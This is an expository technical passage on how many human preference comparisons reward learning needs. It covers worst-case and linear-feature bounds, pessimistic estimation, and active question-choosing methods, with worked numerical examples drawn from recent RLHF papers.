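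Having enough answers doesn't guarantee that a computer can use them. Alanazi and colleagues cite a proof that checking whether a network fits a set of stated preferences is NP-hard, which means no fast method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem remains NP-hard even if each attribute has at most two parents and the outcomes in each comparison differ in at most two attributes. The difficulty disappears when the outcomes differ in only one attribute.

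### Do these bounds explain neural reward models?

A neural reward model belongs to a far larger class. For example, a model with seven billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(112 billion) possible settings, and the finite-class formula with ε = δ = 0.05 requires about 1.6 trillion correct answers. No developer will collect that many, so the bound doesn't help developers decide how many to collect.

The bound is also loose for very small networks. In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with 84 parameters for a simulated running robot. They generated the preferences from the simulator's reward function instead of collecting them from people. After 100 training comparisons, the model predicted 73% of 10,000 preferences correctly. Adding 50 random comparisons raised this to 77%, while adding 50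 chosen by the paper's method instead raised it to 96%. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, the finite-class formula requires about 8,300 random comparisons to guarantee an error of 23% with 95% confidence. The model reached that error with about 150. One small experiment can't establish a guarantee, but it shows that the bound can far exceed the number of comparisons a model needs in practice.

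These are worst-case bounds, so they don't depend on which functions a learner tends to favour among those that fit the data. This tendency, called inductive bias, may be what allows a large network to generalise. To include it in the theory, Skalse suggests assigning a prior probability to each possible target function.

Suppose a code assigns each rule a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another, and the learner adopts the rule with the shortest string that fits the answers. If the user's true rule has a string of L bits, L × ln 2 can replace ln|H| in the formula derived earlier. Learning a 200-bit rule then takes about 2,830 answers with ε = δ = 0.05, even if the class also contains 2^(112 billion) rules with longer strings. For this result to apply to a neural reward model, training would have to favour rules with short strings in some such code, and human preferences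 would have to have short strings in the same code. Both conditions are plausible, but neither follows from the formula.

Chen and colleagues try to avoid counting functions altogether. They bound the distance between the learned parameters and the true ones. For nonlinear rewards, they note, the earlier bound by Zhu and colleagues leaves some error even with infinite data. Their own bound shrinks towards zero, roughly as

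C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of parameters and C depends on the data and the true parameters. In a second version, they replace the unknown true parameters with the learned ones, so that developers could in principle compute the bound and use it to decide what data to collect.

The proof assumes that some setting of the network reproduces the true reward exactly, that the comparisons are independent, and that people's average answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward must also change smoothly with the parameters. For nonlinear rewards, there must be enough comparisons, and the parameters must lie within a limited distance of zero. All else equal, that distance shrinks as d grows.

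The most restrictive assumption is that any small change to the true parameters, in any direction, affects the predicted reward gap in at least one comparison. Each comparison can rule out at most one independent direction in which the predicted gaps stay the same, so the assumption fails whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters. The experiment began with 100 comparisons for 84 parameters, but a model with seven billion parameters would need at least seven billion comparisons. Chen and colleagues say they place no restriction on the complexity of the reward class, but under this assumption the minimum number of comparisons grows with the number of parameters.

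Even seven billion comparisons might not be enough to meet the theorem's condition. If a network adds an adjustable constant to every reward, changing that constant doesn't change the gaps between rewards, so the condition fails no matter how much data there is. The network in the experiment has no such constant in its output layer, but other networks have sets of parameters that can change together without affecting any reward. Errors in those parameters wouldn't harm users, so the condition is stricter than good predictions require.

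Developers can still get a useful guarantee after training. A finished reward model is a single rule, so |H| = 1, and the finite-class formula gives ln(20)/0.05, or 60 answers. If the model's error were above 5%, it would have less than a 5% chance of agreeing with the user in all 60 new random comparisons, assuming the user answers correctly. This is true whether the model has 84 parameters or seven billion. But developers can't use the test to predict how much feedback training will take, and the result applies only to the distribution they drew the 60 comparisons from.

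## How many comparisons does a reward model need?

Counting the possible settings of a large network gave a bound in the trillions. We can get a far more useful answer if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the earlier example with correctness and brevity. Let φ(x, y) be the list of d feature values for reply y to request x, and let θ be the list of d unknown weights. The reward is the weighted sum r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y).

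Zhu and colleagues describe taking the features from a trained language model by removing its last layer and using the numbers that would have entered it. Learning the reward then means learning one weight for each feature. This is a simplification, since InstructGPT's developers could also adjust the rest of the network, but it makes the number of comparisons needed much easier to analyse.

### From answers to weights

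A comparison depends only on the difference between the two replies' features, written zᵢ for comparison i. The reward gap is θ · zᵢ, and the Bradley–Terry model turns it into a preference probability σ(θ · zᵢ), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) is the logistic curve.

The usual way to estimate θ is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make people's actual answers most probable. If 100 people compare the same two replies and 73 prefer the first, the estimated gap is ln(73/27), or about 1.0. If 78 had preferred it, the estimate would have been about 1.3. With many different pairs there is no such simple formula, so a computer searches for the weights θ̂ that minimise the loss

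ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) × Σ ln(probability of answer i under θ).

How far can θ̂ be from the true weights θ*? Zhu and colleagues measure the distance with a norm that depends on the comparisons:

‖v‖²_data = (1/n) × Σ (v · zᵢ)².

If v is the error θ̂ − θ*, this is the mean squared error in the predicted reward gaps over the pairs that people compared. An error in a feature's weight therefore adds very little to it if that feature rarely differed between the two replies.

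The proof begins with the curvature of the loss, because the answers determine the weights more precisely when the loss rises more sharply on either side of its minimum. Each comparison adds curvature in proportion to the slope of the logistic curve at its reward gap. This slope is 1/4 when the gap is zero and falls as the gap grows. If κ is the slope at the largest gap the assumptions allow, the curvature in any direction v is at least κ × ‖v‖²_data.

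The next step is to bound the effect of chance. If people's answers matched their probabilities exactly, the loss would be flat at θ*. In practice, slightly too many people prefer one reply or the other, so the loss slopes slightly there. These deviations are independent and average zero, so they partly cancel. With probability at least 1 − δ, the slope is at most a constant times √((d + ln(1/δ))/n), measured on a scale that matches the data norm. The bound depends on the number of features, d, because chance can tilt the loss in d independent directions.

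Now let Δ = θ̂ − θ*. Moving from θ* to θ̂ can reduce the loss by at most the slope times ‖Δ‖_data, while the curvature adds at least κ‖Δ‖²_data/2. Since θ̂ has the lowest loss of all, the reduction must be at least as large as the addition. Dividing both by ‖Δ‖_data gives

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_data ≤ (C/κ) × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant that is the same for every problem. To keep the typical error in the reward gaps below ε, it is enough to have

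n ≥ C² × (d + ln(1/δ)) / (κ²ε²).

With twenty features, no reward gap above 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 59,000 comparisons would suffice if C were 1. Forty features would raise this to about 111,000. The true value of C may be quite different, so these figures show only that the number of comparisons roughly doubles when the number of features doubles.

Developers often collect rankings instead of single comparisons. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking of K replies into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of four replies gives six. These pairs aren't independent, but Zhu and colleagues show that the estimate still converges to the true weights. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking instead gives a more precise estimate once n is large.

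### When the better reply almost always wins

The factor κ can matter far more than the number of features. If G is the largest possible reward gap, then

κ = 1 / (2 + e^G + e^(−G)).

Zhu and colleagues derive G from a limit L on the size of the features and a limit B on the size of the weights. They state the result with G = LB, but their proof gives G = 2LB, because the features of two replies can differ by up to 2L.

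| Largest reward gap | Chance that the worse reply wins | 1/κ | 1/κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 27% | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 12% | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 | 485 million |

The bound on n is proportional to 1/κ², so allowing reward gaps of up to 5 multiplies it by about 22,600, compared with 16 if every reply had the same reward. The factor is so large because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps. Increasing a gap from 0 to 1 raises the better reply's chance of winning from 50% to 73%, which is easy to detect, but increasing it from 5 to 6 raises the chance only from 99.3% to 99.8%. If 100 people compare two replies with a gap of 5, there is about an even chance that all of them prefer the better one. When they do, a gap of 50 fits their answers even better than a gap of 5, and only the assumed limit on the weights stops the estimate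 from growing.

The bound is probably much too high for most datasets, because it assumes every comparison has the largest gap. If most pairs are close, the real curvature is nearer to 1/4 than to κ. Zhu and colleagues also work out how the estimate varies when n is very large, and their result implies that n needs to grow only with 1/κ at worst. For a gap of 5, that is a factor of 150 instead of 22,600, though it still grows exponentially with the gap.

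Large reward gaps are common where a question has one right answer, since nearly everyone who can recognise the answer will prefer it. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for online feedback, in which people compare new replies while the language model is still training. All earlier bounds on the number of comparisons needed in this setting grew exponentially with the reward range, and some researchers had conjectured that this was unavoidable.

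Chen and colleagues trace the problem to what the model's replies are compared against. Several methods compare a reply from the model in training with one from the original model. As training proceeds, the new reply wins nearly every time, whether it is excellent or just decent, so the comparisons reveal little about how good the new replies are.

Their method, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals. It trains the model to beat a fixed opponent, makes the resulting model the next opponent, and repeats this about R times, where R is the reward range. If an opponent is far below the best possible reply, a model that learns to beat it reliably must have improved by at least some constant amount. The opponents therefore climb towards the best replies in about R rounds. Once a reply is no more than 1 better than its opponent, Chen and colleagues prove that

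reward lost ≤ 20 × R × (win probability lost),

where both losses are relative to the best reply. Without the condition, the multiplier could be exponential in R.

The whole procedure needs on the order of d × R⁷ × ln(N/δ)/ε² comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the number of reward functions under consideration. Leaving constants aside, R⁷ is larger than e^(2R), the growth rate of 1/κ², until R reaches about 6.5. The polynomial bound is therefore worse at R = 5, but better by a factor of almost 50 at R = 10.

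The theorem also requires that the probability of preferring one reply to another be a weighted sum of d known features. A reward that is linear in some features doesn't usually give probabilities that are linear in the same features, so this d may be larger than the number of features in the reward. Chen and colleagues extend the result to other classes with a more general measure of complexity.

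The researchers tested a simplified version on a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, using a reward model in place of people. After three rounds, its win rate on new requests was 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for a standard method that doesn't explore deliberately. To test the explanation itself, they separately trained one model on comparisons between its own latest replies and another on comparisons with the original model's replies. After three rounds, the first beat the original model 91.2% of the time and the second 89.4%. Both differences are in the predicted direction but small, and the tests did not measure how the number of comparisons needed changes with the reward range.

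### Accurate on the data, wrong about the best reply

A small error in the data norm doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four actions, which we can treat as four replies to a medical question. The replies differ in whether they recommend a dose and whether they cite a source. In the true reward, recommending a dose has a weight of −1, because a dose is inappropriate here, and citing a source has a weight of 0.1. The best reply therefore cites a source and recommends no dose.

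Suppose that in 9,999 of 10,000 comparisons, both replies recommend a dose and only one cites a source. These comparisons determine the weight on sources quite precisely. In the remaining comparison, neither reply cites a source and only one recommends a dose. The person should prefer the reply without a dose, but if the two rewards differ by 1, there is a 27% chance that they choose the other reply.

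If that happens, the only evidence about doses is favourable. Maximum likelihood raises the weight on doses as far as the limit on the weights allows, to about 1.4. The assistant then recommends a dose and cites a source for it, a response with a true reward of −0.9. But on new comparisons drawn in the same proportions, this reward model would almost certainly predict the more likely answer 99.99% of the time, so it would pass any ordinary test of accuracy.

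This example has exactly one comparison about doses, however large n becomes, so the expected loss never falls below 0.1. If the proportion of such comparisons stayed fixed, more data would eventually correct the weight. But an assistant that looks for the highest score will tend to find replies whose scores are too high by mistake, and mistakes are largest where there are few comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues repair this with pessimism. The learner keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the answers, and judges each policy by the least favourable of them. This amounts to subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward. In the example the penalty has a simple form:

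penalty = b × √(dose²/1 + source²/9,999),

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the two denominators are the numbers of comparisons that bear on it. The theorem determines b, and its value would be large here. A value of 3 is enough to show what happens.

| Reply | True reward | Fitted reward | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose and source | −0.9 | 1.5 | 3.00 | −1.50 |
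| Dose only | −1.0 | 1.4 | 3.00 | −1.60 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The pessimistic learner picks the best reply. With only 500 comparisons, the penalty for citing a source would be about 0.13, and the learner would pick the reply with neither feature. It would then lose 0.1, while the ordinary learner would lose 1.

The general proof relies on the true weights being among those the learner kept, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, no policy's pessimistic score exceeds its true value. The learner's chosen policy has a pessimistic score at least as high as the best policy's, so its true value is also at least the best policy's pessimistic score. The loss is therefore at most the difference between the best policy's true value and its pessimistic score. This difference depends only on the uncertainty about the best policy,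 so even large errors about other replies do no harm.

Let Λ measure how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best replies. In the example, Λ is about 1 for citing a source and 100 for recommending a dose. The guarantee is

loss ≤ (C/κ) × Λ × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n),

so the number of comparisons grows with Λ². If the data cover the best replies badly, the guarantee still holds relative to any other policy that they cover well.

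Pessimism can also make a learner avoid good actions. If recommending a dose had been an excellent idea, with a weight of +1, the same learner would still have avoided it, because one comparison isn't enough to establish that. Pessimism protects against unfounded optimism but can't replace missing evidence. Zhu and colleagues see a form of pessimism in existing RLHF systems, whose developers penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. This keeps its replies close to the kind that people compared.

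If the comparisons never vary a feature, no method can learn its weight. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove this for offline feedback, which people give before training begins. Suppose some difference between two replies can't be made by adding and subtracting the feature differences that people compared. Then another set of weights would produce the same answers but make a different reply best, and a learner can't do well under both, even with infinitely many comparisons. In the earlier example, this is why a learner can't find the weight of privacy from comparisons about correctness and brevity.

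### Can another method do better?

Pessimistic maximum likelihood is close to the best possible in the worst case. For d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and a large enough n, Zhu and colleagues prove that every method loses at least

C × Λ × √(d/n)

on some problem whose coverage is no worse than Λ, where C is another constant. Their proof uses d/3 requests. For each one, the learner must choose between a familiar reply and an unfamiliar one, which a coin toss makes either better or worse by a small amount Δ. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the unfamiliar reply. It takes about 1/Δ² of those to detect the difference, and the answer for one request reveals nothing about the next, so the total is proportional to dΛ²/Δ².

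Both d and Λ therefore belong in the bound. The lower bound doesn't contain κ, because the rewards in these problems stay within a narrow range, so it gives no reason to think that every method needs 22,600 times as many comparisons when rewards differ more widely.

In the upper bound, halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons, but many actual problems are much easier. For example, suppose a single pair of replies has a gap of 1, so that each answer is right 73% of the time. The majority of 25 answers is wrong about once in 150 cases. With 101 answers, about four times as many, the majority is wrong about once in 2.5 million. The error falls this fast because choosing the better reply doesn't require an exact estimate of the gap.

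Chen and Tan prove a general version of this. Their method converts each observed win rate into an estimated reward gap, then combines the gaps so as to make the result as precise as possible. If people compared A with B and B with C, for example, it can add the two gaps to estimate the one between A and C. Once n is large enough, the expected loss is at most

exp(−n / (C × H)),

where H measures the difficulty of the particular problem. To calculate H, they consider every inferior reply in every situation. For each one, they divide the uncertainty in the data about how it compares with the best reply by Δ², the square of the true gap. H is the largest result. Halving the smallest gap can therefore quadruple the number of comparisons needed.

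Chen and Tan also prove a matching lower bound. For each problem in a broad set, which includes some at every level of difficulty, there is a similar problem, at most eight times as hard, and no method can beat an exponential rate of this order on both. The exponential rate is consistent with the slower one because the slower rate describes the worst case, and the hardest problem can be different for each n. With 10,000 comparisons the hardest problem has a gap of around 0.01, and with a million it has a gap of around 0.001. Chen and Tan's rate applies to one fixed problem, and only once n is large relative to that problem's difficulty. Their constants also depend on the limit on rewards, so the trouble with nearly unanimous answers remains.

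### Feedback from people, data from the environment

So far, we have assumed that the assistant's reply doesn't affect the next request. But when a robot turns left, it changes where it will be for its next decision, so it must learn what its actions do as well as what people want. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) shows that human feedback is needed only for learning what people want.

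Their robot begins by acting without any feedback, until it can predict the results of its actions well enough. It then plans and carries out pairs of runs whose features differ in ways that earlier pairs did not cover. People compare the two runs in each pair only after this stage, so they can make all the comparisons at once without waiting for the robot. The robot fits a reward to their answers by maximum likelihood and computes the behaviour that maximises it.

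Zhan and colleagues consider an environment with S states and A possible actions. Leaving aside the length of a run, limits on the weights and features, and logarithmic factors, their method needs

- (S²Ad + d²/κ²)/ε² pairs of runs in the environment, and
- d²/(κ²ε²) comparisons from people.

With 10,000 states, ten actions, twenty features and 1/κ = 150, the numerator is about 20 billion in the bound on runs and 9 million in the bound on comparisons. Doubling the number of states raises the numerator for runs to 80 billion and leaves the one for comparisons unchanged. An earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues has the same bound on runs but requires a person's answer for every pair. If the environment's dynamics are also linear in known features, Zhan and colleagues can remove the number of states from the bound on runs as well.

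The number of human comparisons here grows with d² instead of d. Zhu and colleagues assume that someone has already collected comparisons with good coverage, while Zhan and colleagues include the work of obtaining that coverage. The same runs can serve several objectives, provided each reward is linear in the same features. People would still have to compare the runs again for each objective, so reusing them saves time in the environment but leaves the number of human comparisons proportional to M.

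Comparing whole runs makes κ a more serious problem, because rewards add up. If a run has 100 steps and each can earn up to 1, the total rewards of two runs can differ by 100, and 1/κ exceeds 10⁴³. Zhan and colleagues therefore also consider comparisons between two actions in the same state. The relevant gap is then the reward lost through a single wrong action, which is small if the robot can recover. If that loss is at most 2, for example, 1/κ is 9.5. But people must then judge each action assuming the robot will behave perfectly afterwards, which may be much harder than saying which of two completed runs went better.

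### Where the number of situations comes back

None of the bounds on human comparisons contains D, but d can depend on D. Any reward over forty yes-or-no features can be written as a weighted sum if every combination of those features gets its own weight. That makes d equal to 2^40, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies as before. Allowing only the forty features and their 780 pairs reduces d to 820. Zhan and colleagues also note that their linear model includes the case where each combination of state and action has its own weight. For 10,000 states and ten actions, d would be 100,000, and d² would be ten billion. The number of comparisons stays low because the model has few weights, not because it is linear, since any reward can be written as a linear function of enough features.

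The number of situations can also affect how many comparisons are needed, through coverage. The forty-feature assistant needs comparisons that vary every feature that matters to the best replies, though not a comparison in every situation. In a larger task space, some features may matter only in rare situations, such as whether a patient is pregnant. A random sample will then contain few comparisons that reveal their weights, and Λ will be large for replies that depend on them. Chen and Tan's measure of difficulty has a similar weakness because it depends on the hardest choice in any situation. Adding situations can raise it but never lower it if the data stay equally informative about the old ones. A near-tie in one new situation can delay the exponential rate even though choosing wrongly there would do almost no harm.

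The bounds also assume that the features are fixed in advance. For a language model, this means that training on text has already produced features whose weighted sum can recover people's preferences. If it has not, extra comparisons will improve the weights but not the features. Developers can let the network adjust its features during reward learning, but then the parameters that determine the features count towards d, and the linear theorem no longer applies.

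Some evidence suggests that a learner doesn't need a short list of features in advance. In *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) analyse deep networks whose inputs contain many numbers but vary in only a few underlying ways. A photograph of a robot arm may have a million pixels, for instance, while the arm's position depends on six joint angles. They prove that a network of suitable size can use this structure to keep the amount of data needed from growing exponentially with the number of pixels. Their theorem is about estimating how well a given policy performs, which is easier than finding the best one, and the guarantee is strongest when the reward changes smoothly. A preference that changes abruptly, such as refusing a request as soon as the user turns out to be a child, could require much more data.

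## How much is saved by choosing the questions?

The bounds on random examples assume the learner takes whatever situations come up. A learner that chooses its own questions can skip those whose answers it can already predict.

The counting argument used earlier for ranking four replies applies to any finite hypothesis class. Since q comparisons can distinguish at most 2^q possibilities, a learner that must identify one of |H| rules needs at least log₂|H| comparisons in the worst case. For the 3^40 conjunctions over forty features, the minimum is 64. The finite-class bound for random examples was 939, and that guaranteed only an error of at most 5%.

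The same count also limits how much choosing the questions well can save. With arbitrary preferences, the learner still needs D questions. If people have M objectives with nothing in common, and each could follow any of |H| rules, there are |H|^M combinations, so the learner needs at least M × log₂|H| questions. Well-chosen questions can reduce the number needed for each objective, but the total still grows in proportion to M.

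For some classes, a learner can't get close to the minimum because no question splits the remaining rules evenly. One example is the class of conjunctions that fix the values of all forty features. Each situation satisfies exactly one of these 2^40 rules. When the learner asks about a situation, the user will almost always prefer the second reply, and that answer eliminates only one rule. The learner may need 2^40 − 1 questions, although the counting bound is 40.

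### Halving, with and without wrong answers

Choosing the questions saves the most when the learner is looking for a threshold. Suppose again that a user prefers the more cautious reply above a dose of t milligrams, and that the doses in users' questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. A learner with random examples could set its threshold at the lowest dose for which the user wanted caution. With 1,000 examples, that dose is about 1 milligram above t on average, which makes the error about 0.001. To be 95% confident of an error this low, the learner needs about 3,000 examples.

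A learner that chooses its questions first asks about 500 milligrams. If the user wants caution there, t is no higher than 500, and the learner next asks about 250. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to less than 1 milligram. In general, an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random examples but only log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. An error of one in a million takes about a million random examples or 20 chosen ones.

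If the doses are not evenly spread, the learner can collect a few thousand requests without answers, sort them by dose, and ask about the middle one. The learner still needs many requests, but these accumulate through ordinary use. Choosing which requests to ask about saves people time by reducing the number of answers they have to give.

A single wrong answer would send this learner into the wrong half of the range for good. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, independently of one another. The learner can ask each question 30 times and follow the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the chance of a wrong majority to

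e^(−2 × 30 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.0045,

where 0.3 is the difference between 20% and 50%. The chance of a wrong majority on any of the ten questions is then below 5%, at a cost of 300 answers. An exact calculation shows that 15 repetitions, or 150 answers, would be enough.

This works because the error rate stays at 20% however close the question is to the threshold. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate approaches 50% as the question gets closer. Suppose the reward gap is one hundredth of the distance from t in milligrams. At a distance of 200 milligrams, the user picks the better reply 88% of the time. At 10 milligrams, this falls to 52.5%, and the question must be asked about 2,650 times for the majority answer to be right 99.5% of the time. At 1 milligram, it must be asked about 265,000 times. Halving the distance quadruples the number of repetitions, and a halving search keeps moving closer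 to t, so the total grows like 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). At a distance of 1 milligram, the user hardly cares which reply is better, so the learner should usually stop earlier and accept a rougher threshold.

### Preferences in several dimensions

Most preferences depend on more than one number. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) consider n objects with known positions in a d-dimensional space. A person prefers whichever object is closer to an ideal point, which the learner doesn't know. The objects could be songs, positioned by tempo and loudness. Each comparison of two songs shows which side of the line halfway between them contains the ideal point.

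A hundred songs have about 10^158 possible orders, so sorting them takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case. If the songs lie in a two-dimensional space, only about 12 million of those orders are possible, and the lower bound falls to 24 comparisons. For n songs in d dimensions, the bound is about 2d × log₂ n when n is large.

Jamieson and Nowak's method comes within a constant factor of this bound on average. It adds the songs one at a time in random order. Before asking about a pair, it checks whether the boundary between the two songs crosses the region where the ideal point could still be. If not, the earlier answers already settle the comparison. The region shrinks so quickly that by the time the kth song is added, the chance that any given comparison with an earlier song is still open is on the order of 1/k². There are k − 1 such comparisons, so the kth song needs on the order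 of 1/k questions, and the total over all the songs is on the order of log n.

A learner that picks comparisons at random needs far more of them. Each possible order corresponds to a small region with at least d boundaries, and each boundary corresponds to a pair of items. The learner can't be certain of the order until it has compared all of those pairs. With 100 songs in two dimensions, it would need about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible comparisons to have an even chance of being certain. The difference is so large partly because the goal is a perfect ranking. A learner that was allowed to get 5% of the pairs wrong would need far fewer random comparisons.

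The average in this result treats all possible orders as equally likely. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of objects can require n − 1 questions. People who answer a question wrongly may also give the same answer when asked again, in which case repeating the question doesn't help. For this case, Jamieson and Nowak give a method that finds a probably approximately correct ranking with on the order of d × log² n comparisons.

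### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, used chosen questions to learn what people want from the US system for allocating donor hearts. Participants compared two summaries of what an allocation policy would achieve, rather than two patients. Each summary gave figures for six measures: life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list, the overall transplant rate, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and the distance each heart travels. The paper calls these measures objectives, but in this report's terms they are features of one reward function, a weighted sum with d = 6.

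Any method needs on the order of d × log(1/ε) questions to find the weights to within ε. The proof counts how many lists of weights fit into the space if every two are more than 2ε apart. No single estimate can be within ε of two of them, so each list must produce a different sequence of answers. With six weights and ε = 0.05, at least 9,000 such lists fit. Participants could also answer "too close to call", so each question has three possible answers. Eight questions allow only 6,561 sequences, so at least nine are needed.

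The linear form is essential here. Zilberstein and colleagues also show that if two people may have any preferences in which an improvement is never a loss, finding the outcome with the highest total value can require an amount of communication exponential in d. Nisan and Segal prove a similar result for auctions.

In the first of the method's two phases, the learner tracks all the weights consistent with the answers so far and finds a central point among them. It then asks a question that cuts through this point, so either answer rules out a large part of them. This works quickly at first but can stall when the learner needs high precision. After at most 30 questions, the learner switches to a list of millions of possible outcomes. A participant's favourite outcome on this list has its six numbers in nearly the same proportions as her weights, so finding it reveals the weights. The learner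 draws a random sample from the list, asks enough comparisons to sort the sample, and removes every outcome from the list that cannot beat the current favourite under any weights still possible. It repeats this until few outcomes remain. The expected number of questions grows roughly with d² × log²(1/ε), the square of the theoretical minimum.

In simulations with six features, randomly chosen questions never reached the required accuracy within 250 questions. The first phase alone took up to about 50, and the second alone took more than 100 when ε was small. Combining the two phases took fewer questions than using either alone. A competing method with a nearly optimal bound needed about as many questions as the combination, but the combination had 30% less error when the simulated answers were noisy.

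The researchers then recruited people from academic communities, and 26 completed the study. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded those who gave up, which happened after 8.3 questions on average. Each of the 26 also answered ten random questions as a check. The learned weights predicted 80% of these answers, excluding those of "too close to call", or 93.6% if a prediction could be off by up to 0.1. The mathematical guarantee did not fully hold for real people. If preferences had been exactly linear and answers consistent, weights within 0.05 of the truth would have put every prediction within about 0.07, and the second figure would have been 100%.

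Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting score. In a simulation based on patient records from 2019, this policy achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for current US policy. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years achieved 92% without any participants' answers, so most of the improvement over current policy didn't depend on the forty questions.

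### Cutting away reward functions in batches

A weighted sum of six features is easy to represent geometrically, but a neural reward model is not. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, adapt the idea of cutting to neural networks that score a robot's movements. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner finds sixteen networks that fit the answers so far.
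2. It plans movements with these networks and looks for pairs of movements on which they disagree. At least five of the sixteen must dissent from the rest. It collects ten such pairs and asks a person which movement in each is better.
3. It discards every reward function that conflicts with any of the ten answers.

If one of the ten answers is wrong, the third step permanently discards the true reward function. Xie and colleagues prevent this with a vote. Each reward function gets one vote for every answer it agrees with, and the learner keeps those with enough votes. If the learner allows for two wrong answers in ten, eight votes are enough. It then always keeps the true reward function, as long as no batch has more than two wrong answers.

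When all answers are right, the number of questions needed for error ε with confidence 1 − δ is at most on the order of

ζ × (d × ln ζ + ln(ln(1/ε)/δ)) × ln(1/ε),

where d is the VC dimension. The number ζ, called the disagreement coefficient, measures how widely the nearly correct rules disagree among themselves. Thresholds within 1% of the true one disagree only about doses in a band 2% wide, so ζ is 2. Conjunctions that fix all forty features are all nearly correct, since each differs from the true one in only two situations. But together they disagree about every situation, which makes ζ about 2^39 and the bound useless.

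Each batch in the proof is large enough that the surviving rules err in at most 1/(2ζ) of the situations still in dispute. By the definition of ζ, each batch then at least halves the share of situations in dispute, which gives the factor ln(1/ε). If some answers are wrong, the vote guarantees that the true reward function survives, but the theorem no longer limits how many questions it takes to eliminate the others.

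Xie and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. A program answered the questions using the true reward, then reversed a fixed share of the answers. The table compares the method's scores on three of the tasks with those of a standard method that fits a Bradley–Terry model.

| Task | Score with true reward | Standard, no wrong answers | Batch cutting, no wrong answers | Standard, 30% wrong | Batch cutting, 30% wrong |
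|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 149 | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
| Walking | 473 | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
| Standing up | 210 | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

The researchers gave batch cutting an advantage by supplying the true share of wrong answers. In a separate test on walking with 20% wrong answers, setting the method to allow for 30% did little harm, but setting it to allow for none reduced the score sharply. The program also reversed answers to easy and hard questions alike, whereas people make more mistakes on close calls. The standard method also used disagreement to choose its questions, so the table measures robustness to errors and not the saving from choosing questions.

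### Spending answers on undecided pairs

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) focuses on close calls. The learner has a fixed collection of reply pairs, and the difference in reward between the two replies in each pair is a weighted sum of known features. It must identify the better reply in every pair with probability at least 1 − δ. For each pair, it keeps a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true difference. Many earlier methods ask about the pair with the widest interval. But if an interval runs from 1 to 5, the first reply is clearly better and the exact difference doesn't matter. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is much narrower, but it includes zero, so either reply could be better.

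The learner first spreads some questions across the collection to get a rough estimate of the weights. Then, in each round, it calculates how to divide its questions to shrink the intervals of the undecided pairs most efficiently, asks those questions, and fits the weights again. It drops every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a cutoff that halves each round. Once no pairs remain, the learner asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the final weights to the new answers only. It repeats the questions because the formula for the intervals assumes that earlier answers did not influence which questions were chosen.

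The main term in the number of questions depends on the collection. Like Chen and Tan's measure of difficulty, it is set by the pair with the largest ratio of uncertainty to squared gap. Zhao and Jun prove that, ignoring logarithms, no method that works on every such problem can improve on this term by more than a factor that depends on the largest gap. The full bound has other terms, including one for the first stage that grows roughly with d², and these may dominate when no gap is very small.

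They also propose a simpler learner, which always asks about the pair whose interval extends furthest past zero on its shorter side. Suppose answers about any one of d pairs give no information about the others, and the gap is 1 in every pair except the last, where it is ε. A learner that always asks about the widest interval divides its questions almost equally among the pairs and needs on the order of d/ε² questions. The simpler learner needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With twenty pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 questions versus 120, ignoring constants and logarithms. If all twenty gaps were 0.1, both learners would need about 2,000, because no pair would be easy.

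Zhao and Jun tested the simpler learner on recorded human comparisons from Anthropic, using features from a small language model. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted preferences more accurately than five other ways of choosing questions, including random choice. It was also better at picking the best of eight replies, as judged by two larger reward models, though some of those differences were within the margin of error. In a test of the full method with artificial preferences, always asking about the pair with the smallest estimated gap worked worst. This approach concentrated on the hard pairs, which all depended on the same combination of features, and learned too little about the rest.

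### How many labels do language models save?

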